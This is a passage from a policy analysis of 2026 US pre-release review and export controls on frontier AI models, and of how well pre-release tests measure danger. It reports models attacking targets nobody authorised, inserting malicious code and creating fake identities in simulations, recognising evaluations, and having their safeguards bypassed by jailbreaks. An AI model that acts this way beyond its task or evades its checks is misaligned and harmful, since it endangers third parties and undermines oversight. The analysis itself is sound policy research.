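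Export control law allows the Commerce Department to require a licence to send certain technology abroad. Sharing that technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains why AI models fit these rules badly. The rules assume that an item moves from one country to another, but model weights typically stay on American servers while people abroad use them over the internet. It remains unsettled whether the law covers that use. Anthropic complied with the directive, which the government has since lifted.

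The Commerce Department eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "a license will no longer be required" for listed organisations to use Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig had meanwhile advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

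### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and that the government learned of it, but they disagree about how dangerous the bypass was and how Anthropic responded.

The administration's account comes mainly from unnamed officials quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. According to these officials, Amazon and five other companies found a method that gave Fable's users the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new order. When they raised the problem, the company dismissed it and claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. The officials concluded that they could not trust Anthropic to fix the fault unless forced to.

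A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The source said officials first called without giving details and asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. It amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and it revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. When the company later tested other models on the same problems, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tried could do the same, including small, cheap ones.

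Anthropic's account is better supported on this point because it names the models it compared, so others can repeat the comparison, although the company was testing its own product. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If so, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another part had treated as a threat to national security.

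To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. If Anthropic's account is right, the shutdown was a wrongful refusal that still affects users through these blocked requests. If the administration is right, weeks of government testing had missed a serious fault, and the public had access to a dangerous model for three days.

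The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The system would score each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two measures.

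### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

The government next intervened before a launch, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release.

OpenAI agreed, and the preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. But Quartz (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

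OpenAI rated the model below the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the delay as "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it expected a refusal to delay the release further.

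CAISI carried out further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI released the model two days later. In the same article, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official rejected that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

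Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer. He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". This review was fairly quick, with the public release coming 13 days after the preview began.

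### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its framework for future reviews by the 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. The order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended meetings at the White House on 4 August. A second Axios article, also called *Scoop* (2026), reports these main points:

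- The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It does not restrict open models once developers have released them.
- Only some government employees may use a model during the 30 days. They must keep it in a high-security environment and log who has access.
- Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge.

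Officials also encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic because examiners see the safeguards the public will encounter. But it leaves out the earlier stage at which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. It also makes any delay more expensive, since the company has already spent the money and planned the launch.

Like the licensing bills, the framework does not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model, because it excludes open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that.

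Large companies had the best view of the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft were also at the August meeting, along with some smaller companies. Some smaller firms have therefore seen the framework, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy strengthens the biggest laboratories while everyone else has to guess at the rules.

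A small developer whose model is well below the threshold loses little by not seeing the framework, but a company catching up to larger rivals is at a disadvantage. It has to decide how much to spend on security and when to promise customers a launch without knowing whether the government will want the model for a month first, while its rivals can plan for that month.

The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner listed unresolved questions, including whether the government may share the models it receives with other countries.

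### Releases in October and November

Google released its next models in stages. On 30 September it showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has sections on a "trusted access" programme and independent external testing. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October. It had opened the model to paying developers and businesses by 10 November, according to *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026).

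This resembles the sequence in the order, with trusted partners first and everyone else later, but the resemblance does not prove that officials asked for a staged release. Anthropic had chosen the same approach for Mythos in April, before the order, and a company may have its own reasons for wanting defenders to have a powerful model first.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. The government's part in either launch is unclear. In June Anthropic had promised officials early access to any model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, so it may well have given them Fable 5.2. But the order doesn't require companies or the government to disclose a review. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models (De Mooy, 2026, *Five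 Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

### Whether the review is a licence

The table compares the review and the export controls with the usual features of a licence.

| | Ordinary licence | Review under the order | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute forbids the activity without permission | None; the order disclaims any mandatory licence | Export control law, though it may not cover use over the internet |
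| Criteria | Usually published | Classified threshold and unpublished framework | None published |
| Deadline | Often set by law | 30 days for the government's turn, with no stated consequence if it passes | None; Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days |
| Reasons | Usually given in writing | Not required | A letter without specific details, according to Anthropic |
| Appeal | To a senior official, tribunal or court | None in the order | Within the Commerce Department, with little review by courts |

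A company can skip the review without breaking the law, so the review on its own is not a licence. The export controls, however, created a literal licence requirement, as the wording of Lutnick's letter shows. It applied only to use by foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't serve Americans separately, so for 18 days it needed the government's permission to offer Fable 5 to anyone.

The events of June are good evidence that de facto licensing had begun, since it does not need a legal duty. According to a Politico report cited by Bove, Amodei resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government then ordered the restriction. Two weeks later OpenAI received its own request and complied, although it would have preferred an open launch. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, as the White House says, but it had just seen the government order a restriction after another developer resisted.

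There is less evidence since then. GPT-5.6 is the only model a company is known to have held back before launch at officials' request. Google's staged releases are consistent with this pattern but do not confirm it, and the public does not know how many models the government has reviewed or whether it has objected to any. The label "de facto licensing" therefore fits the most capable closed American models in the summer of 2026, and may still fit them. It does not apply to open models or to the many companies whose models are less advanced.

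China's filing system is also licensing in practice, but Chinese companies can at least read the national standard and its pass marks, and the regulator publishes a list of the services it has accepted. An American developer may not know the threshold or the results of other developers' reviews.

### Criticism from left and right

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. It accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that secret rules make abuse easy. A president could approve one company's model and delay a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other.

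These examples are hypothetical, but Anthropic had reason to worry about retaliation. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the two sides were still in court. There is no direct evidence that this dispute led to the export controls, but the government published neither its criteria nor its reasons, so it can't easily show that the dispute played no part.

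Some critics on the right make a similar complaint. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) quote Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, describing an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

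Other critics focused on the effect abroad. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The ban also shut out the safety institutes of allied countries, which could have helped look for faults. Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that the shutdown undermined the administration's plan to sell American AI to the world. He compares it to the damage American technology firms suffered in 2013, when leaked documents revealed the extent of NSA surveillance. Foreign banks and hospitals that build their systems on an American model now know that Washington can switch it off without warning.

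### The administration's defence and a fairer procedure

The administration argues in its defence that testing is voluntary, that companies decide when to release their models, and that it acted on Fable only because Anthropic did not take a security problem seriously. There is also a reasonable case for moving quickly, because Mythos showed that models could find software flaws faster than people could repair them, and Congress had not created any procedure for dealing with that. Some secrecy is justified too, because a developer that knew the exact benchmark questions could train its model to fail them, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worried the NSA most.

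De Mooy accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable, but argues that the government can publish the rules while keeping its tests secret. For decades, American export controls listed the key lengths at which encryption products needed a licence, while the methods for assessing those products stayed classified. The government could likewise name the kinds of cyber ability that trigger a review, so that developers could predict before training ends whether their models would be covered.

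Anthropic's position is close to this. On the day of the shutdown, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the directive did not meet that standard. It later called for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would suit Anthropic, which had suffered from a rule applied to it alone. But a fixed procedure would also protect its rivals, and the government could use the power Anthropic requested to block the company's own models.

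The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. De Mooy's proposal also covers the ordinary review. Officials would have to choose from a short list of outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a fixed-length delay, and explain their choice in writing. The developer could appeal to another authority, and the government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

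If the deadline passed without a decision, the developer could release the model, as drug companies could release new drugs under the 1938 US drug law. Officials who wanted more time would have to cite the law that allowed it.

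## What tests before release can show

Every scheme for approving AI models assumes that examiners can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, at least most of the time. If they couldn't, even a fair review procedure would not help much.

A test can show what a model is able to do, whether its safeguards hold, or how it behaves in a particular use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its models, has separate sections on capabilities, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) and on misbehaviour in realistic work.

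### Different tests for a hiring tool and a frontier model

A regulator judging a hiring tool mainly needs to know how it behaves in use, especially whether it discriminates. Examiners can check this with realistic CVs, as Singapore's guidance recommends. The underlying model's general ability matters less, since a model that passes a law exam can still mark down applicants with foreign names. Safeguards matter only because an applicant can hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to recommend them.

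This kind of test has no agreed form yet. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that AI auditors lack standard tools and metrics like those auditors use in finance and health care. But the harm is measurable, and a large employer makes enough decisions in a few weeks to check whether the test's result was right.

For a frontier model, a regulator needs to consider ability and safeguards together. A model that can't help anyone attack a power company needs no safeguard against such requests, and one that could help may still be safe to offer if it reliably refuses. Examiners therefore measure ability with the safeguards switched off, which shows what someone who stole the weights could do, and test the safeguards separately. Behaviour matters too, because developers now sell these models as agents, and agents can do harm that nobody requested, as when OpenAI's models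 attacked Hugging Face without being asked.

### What the government institutes do

The American testing office, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers take part voluntarily and often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and CAISI's agreements allow classified testing.

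In September 2025 CAISI published a test of models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already released. Using a common jailbreak, its examiners got one of the models to comply with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The office has since stopped publishing its results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent leader and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

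The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still publishes results but also depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. In September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. Two weeks later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that OpenAI and Anthropic might keep new models from it. AISI nevertheless published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

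The American order allows officials up to 30 days with a model. AISI describes its effort in attempts and tokens instead of days. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test from April 2026. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time at expert level. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025.

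AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI concluded that Mythos was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network, because the range had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

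AISI also examines what models do without being asked. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it hacking exercises in a full simulation, with its cyber filters off, to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model attacked such targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. It also created fake identities and inserted malicious code into simulated open-source projects, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

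Testing can itself be dangerous. AISI used a simulation partly because its own agents had misbehaved in July 2026, when it gave them internet access. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding that agents took unsanctioned action online 19 times in 122 attempts, with no known harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing by 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a law had required those tests before release, the pause would have delayed the release of every new model.

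### A failed attack is weak evidence of safety

A model that completes an attack in a test has the ability to do it. A model that fails may still have it, because the examiners may have given it poor instructions, stopped too early or been unlucky. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 5 per cent of attempts. Examiners who try ten times have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no success at all, while a criminal who tries 100 times has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

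Mythos Preview also attempted a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It failed in April, and AISI warned that this didn't prove the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

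Scores also depend on how much computing examiners allow. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its ranges, and Mythos's results were still improving at that limit. For the shorter tasks that AISI uses to track progress, the cap is 2.5 million. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. Without the cap, it solved all six every time, so the cap had lowered its score.

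Tests also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded that trend. AISI built a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It expected this range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run.

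A clean result on a behaviour test is also hard to trust because the model may know it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

### Changes after the test

Examiners test one version of a model, but developers keep changing it. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. That increase alone could be luck, because two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version also succeeded on Cooling Tower, which makes it more likely that the model really improved.

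Customers also change models by connecting them to other software. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations warns that a model that looks unremarkable on its own could become a potent hacking tool inside an automated system. The FDA's change control plans cover changes a device maker can list in advance, but nobody can list every tool users will connect to a general-purpose model.

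Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, meaning train it further for a new purpose. Examiners can partly anticipate the results by fine-tuning the model themselves. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as high risk. But the test used the training methods of 2025, and people can apply better ones to the same weights in later years.

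### Safeguards under attack by the public

Outsiders often break safeguards after launch because far more people are trying. In early 2025 Anthropic described a filter meant to block questions about dangerous weapons. The company had invited people to search a prototype for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a safeguard across a whole range of forbidden questions, and 183 participants failed to find one in an estimated 3,000 hours. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public as an eight-level challenge. Within a week four people had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The comparison isn't exact, because the revised filter refused fewer harmless questions. But outsiders also found a way round Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch.

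A test can still measure how much work it takes to bypass a model's safeguards. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. An approval rule could set a minimum number of hours, though one person who succeeds can publish the method for everyone else.

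### Clinical endpoints and AI thresholds

Drug regulators also use tests to predict what will happen after release, but they usually have a better measure. In a clinical trial, researchers recruit people similar to those who will take the drug, assign some of them to a placebo or an existing treatment, and compare the groups on an outcome chosen in advance, called an endpoint. If the endpoint is survival, such as the share of patients alive after five years, the trial measures the drug's benefit directly.

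An AI threshold, such as completing a simulated attack, is only a proxy for whether release would lead to more successful attacks. Medicine uses proxies too, and some have failed badly. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often came before sudden death. A trial then found that patients taking them died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. AI regulators cannot check their thresholds with an equivalent trial, because it would mean giving the model to a random half of potential attackers.

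NIST observes that claims about an AI system's ability often don't match what the benchmark measured. For example, correct answers to mathematics questions don't necessarily show mathematical reasoning. According to Executive Gov, NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A drug trial samples from a population of patients that doctors can describe, but examiners have no complete list of cyberattacks to sample from.

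Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test. Secret questions, such as those Chinese officials use, make this harder but don't guarantee a better measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which developers compete on benchmark scores. Hiding the questions narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers present this result as a hypothesis to test in real markets.

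The closest AI equivalent of a clinical trial is an uplift study, which measures the danger a model adds, as the test in S. 5616 would have done. In November 2026 the American government asked for comments on draft guidance for such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A month earlier the company Scale AI had published a benchmark for chemistry risks, the first from its partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This work is at an early stage, and NIST writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge".

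### Approval without certainty

Supporters of approval reply that officials don't need one decisive test because they can ask for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. California requires safety cases from driverless car companies. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can attack company networks, and claims that public access won't noticeably help criminals. Because the model has this ability, the claim has to rest on safeguards. If a filter stops 99 per cent of malicious requests, and each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, a criminal who tries 200 times has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore needs more evidence, such as proof that it closes an account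 after five blocked requests, which would cut the criminal's chance to about 5 per cent. An examiner would then ask how easily a banned user can open a new account, which no test of the model alone would reveal.

Safety cases can become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed the aircraft was already safe. AI developers have an incentive to find their own products safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This overlooks government institutes, which also test models, but they examine few and depend on the companies for access.

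Another option is staged release, in which a developer starts with a small group of users and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This works well for a hiring tool. A vendor could run the tool alongside human recruiters at a few employers, without showing them its scores, and compare those scores with their decisions before anyone relies on it. Staged release reveals less about the misuse of a frontier model. Trusted partners don't want to commit crimes, so months without an incident among them are weak evidence of what the public will do. The main benefit here is that defenders get extra time to repair their systems. Ferren, Nguyen's colleague, doubts that they can use this time fully, because finding flaws is often easier than installing the repairs, which organisations such as school districts and water treatment plants struggle to do.

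Officials can accept more uncertainty if they can withdraw a model later. Withdrawal can't undo harm that has already happened, and it is almost useless once the weights are public, so a regulator would need stronger evidence before letting a developer publish them.

Even an imperfect test can reveal a serious danger. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, while GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching. Still, the results imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate above about 78 per cent under those conditions. That is enough for a regulator to require strong safeguards before release, even though failing on the range would not have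 shown that the model was safe.

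## How the cases differ, and when approval is worth its cost

The tables below compare the nine cases, first before release and then after it. California's driverless permits represent cars, because ordinary American cars need no approval. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, represents the licensing proposals.

| Case | What triggers the duty | Who tests | Who has the burden of proof | Deadline for officials | If officials say nothing |
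|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (FDA) | Medical purpose; the risk class sets the route | Company | Company | Targets of 90 to 320 days | No sale, unless the device is exempt |
| Aircraft and reactors | A new design or a change to one | Applicant, with official checks | Applicant | 18 months for a new reactor; no fixed limit for aircraft | No flight or construction |
| Driverless cars (California) | Use on public roads | Company | Company | 30 business days to check the form; none to decide | The cars stay off the road |
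| Voluntary guidance | Nothing | Firm, if it chooses | Whoever sues or prosecutes under general law | None | Release goes ahead |
| Disclosure (SB 53) | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Attorney general | None | Release goes ahead |
| High-risk AI (EU) | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Provider; an outside body for some | Provider, though officials may never look | None | Most providers sell once they have signed |
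| Public chatbots (China) | Generative AI offered to the public | Company, then officials | Company | 30 working days on paper, often months | No launch |
| Licensing bill (S. 2938) | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | Developer must supply data, but there is no pass mark | None | Unclear |
| Federal review (Order 14409) | Classified cyber threshold | Federal agencies | Nobody | 30 days | Developer may release |

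| Case | Appeal | Updates | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (FDA) | Within the agency, then in court | New application for a significant change, unless an approved plan covers it | Recall, or loss of approval |
| Aircraft and reactors | Within the agency, then in court | Review of the changed and affected parts | Grounding or shutdown |
| Driverless cars (California) | Hearing before the DMV's director or an appointee | Approval for new areas, roads or vehicles, but not for ordinary software updates | Suspension or limits, at once if necessary |
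| Voluntary guidance | Not needed | Firm decides | Only under other laws |
| Disclosure (SB 53) | Developer defends itself if the state sues | New report for a substantial change | None |
| High-risk AI (EU) | National procedures and courts | New assessment for a substantial change, unless planned | Order to withdraw |
| Public chatbots (China) | None in the filing rules | Company reports changes; officials seldom repeat the review | Fines or removal |
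| Licensing bill (S. 2938) | None in the bill | No separate rule | None over a developer that complies |
| Federal review (Order 14409) | None in the order | No public rule | None; the government used export controls instead |

### What the working approval schemes share

Four of the nine arrangements can keep a product off the market until officials approve it: those for medical devices, aircraft and reactors, driverless cars in California, and chatbots in China. All four also let officials act after release. The 737 MAX and Cruise cases show why they need that power.

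The older schemes rest on tests that specialists already accept, such as clinical trials and stall tests. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) argue that regulators should do most of the investigating in industries such as aerospace, where methods for evaluating harm are well established. They would leave more of the investigating to firms in industries such as digital platforms, where officials find harm costly to assess. Frontier AI looks more like their third example, gene editing, where the two sides should share the work because firms can't easily spare their specialists and regulators lack expertise.

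Even under strict schemes, most products never face a full review. About 1 per cent of the AI devices on the FDA's list went through premarket approval, most makers of high-risk AI in the EU will assess their own systems, and China lets products built on a filed model register instead.

S. 2938 and the federal review protect applicants less than the older American arrangements do, because neither one offers a published standard or an appeal.

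### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require approval for every new general-purpose model. All the numbers here are invented. One model in 100 is dangerous and would cause harm worth H if released. A test catches 60 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the safe ones. The review delays each model, which costs society $0.3 billion, and each wrongful refusal costs $2 billion. Compared with free release, approval pays when, in billions of dollars,

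0.01 × 0.6 × H > 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 2

The right-hand side is 0.399, so H must exceed about $66.5 billion.

Of 1,000 models, ten are dangerous. The test catches six of them and misses four. It also blocks about 50 safe models, so nearly nine in ten refusals are mistakes. The delays cost $300 billion and the wrongful refusals $99 billion, so approval is worth its cost only if preventing six disasters is worth more than $399 billion.

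Comparing approval with free release favours approval, because governments can publish guidance instead. Suppose guidance costs nothing and already prevents 30 per cent of the harm. If the test would have caught all of that harm too, approval adds 30 percentage points, and the threshold doubles to $133 billion. If guidance and the test work independently, approval prevents 60 per cent of the remaining 70 points, or 42 points, and the threshold is $95 billion. The threshold therefore depends on whether guidance improves the same models that the test would stop.

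The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Harm above which approval pays |
|---|---|
| None | $66.5 billion |
| The test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models | $44 billion |
| The test catches 30 per cent | $133 billion |
| The test wrongly blocks 20 per cent of safe models | $116 billion |
| Delay costs $0.1 billion a model | $33 billion |
| Delay costs $3 billion a model | $517 billion |
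| One model in ten is dangerous | $6.5 billion |
| One model in 1,000 is dangerous | $667 billion |
| Guidance prevents 30 per cent of the harm, all of which the test would catch | $133 billion |

### What the two sides are disputing

**Size of harm.** On these numbers, approval will seem worth its cost to people who fear a pandemic, but not to those who expect AI to cause at most a few billion dollars of damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the few published estimates of the harm. For each kind of cyberattack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without AI. It estimates that public access to a model with Mythos Preview's abilities would add $67.9 billion of harm a year.

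This is close to the threshold in the example only by coincidence, and the estimate is rough. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, as an illustration. They scaled the total to an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range alone moves their result from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Almost three-quarters of the harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, which defenders also use AI to stop. If defenders prevented 75 per cent of that harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

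If criminals can get an equally capable model elsewhere after six months, refusing approval prevents only about half of the yearly harm. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in June that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity in two evaluations. Where that is true, refusing to approve an American model prevents little harm.

**Quality of tests.** Tests are much better at detecting common failures than rare ones, a difference that a single catch rate doesn't show. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result on 520 questions should shift the odds between two possible rates of harmful answers. If the rates are 1 per cent and half that, the clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If they are one in 10,000 and half that, it shifts the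 odds by less than 3 per cent. An assumed catch rate of 60 per cent may therefore be reasonable for frequent failures but far too high for rare, catastrophic ones.

A regulator could lower the threshold more cheaply by hiring better attackers than by adding questions to its test. In one of Kaur's illustrations, one attempt at a skilled attack that works on 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 routine questions.

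**Losses from delay.** Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball's argument that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of review is expensive for them. The developer's loss can be larger than society's, because if customers buy a rival's model in the meantime, the rival gains much of what the developer loses. But if a rule delays every leading model, customers have no substitute and go without the better tool until the review ends.

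Opponents of approval usually expect guidance, backed by the threat of lawsuits, to prevent much of the harm. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show that a developer that must pay for all the harm it causes will make the right choice if it agrees with society about the risk. This approach fails when the developer is more optimistic than society, because it underestimates how much it will have to pay.

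Suppose a model could cause $100 billion of damage, and its developer could pay for it. The public puts the chance of this at 1 per cent, which makes the expected loss $1 billion. The developer puts it at 0.1 per cent, which makes the expected loss $100 million. A developer expecting $500 million in profit will release the model, although the public would expect a net loss. The government can't correct this with a tax based on the developer's beliefs, because it doesn't know them and the developer has a reason to misreport them. This argument for requiring approval assumes that the public's estimate is right. If the developer's is right, approval based on the public's estimate blocks a useful model.

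### Why the result favours tiers

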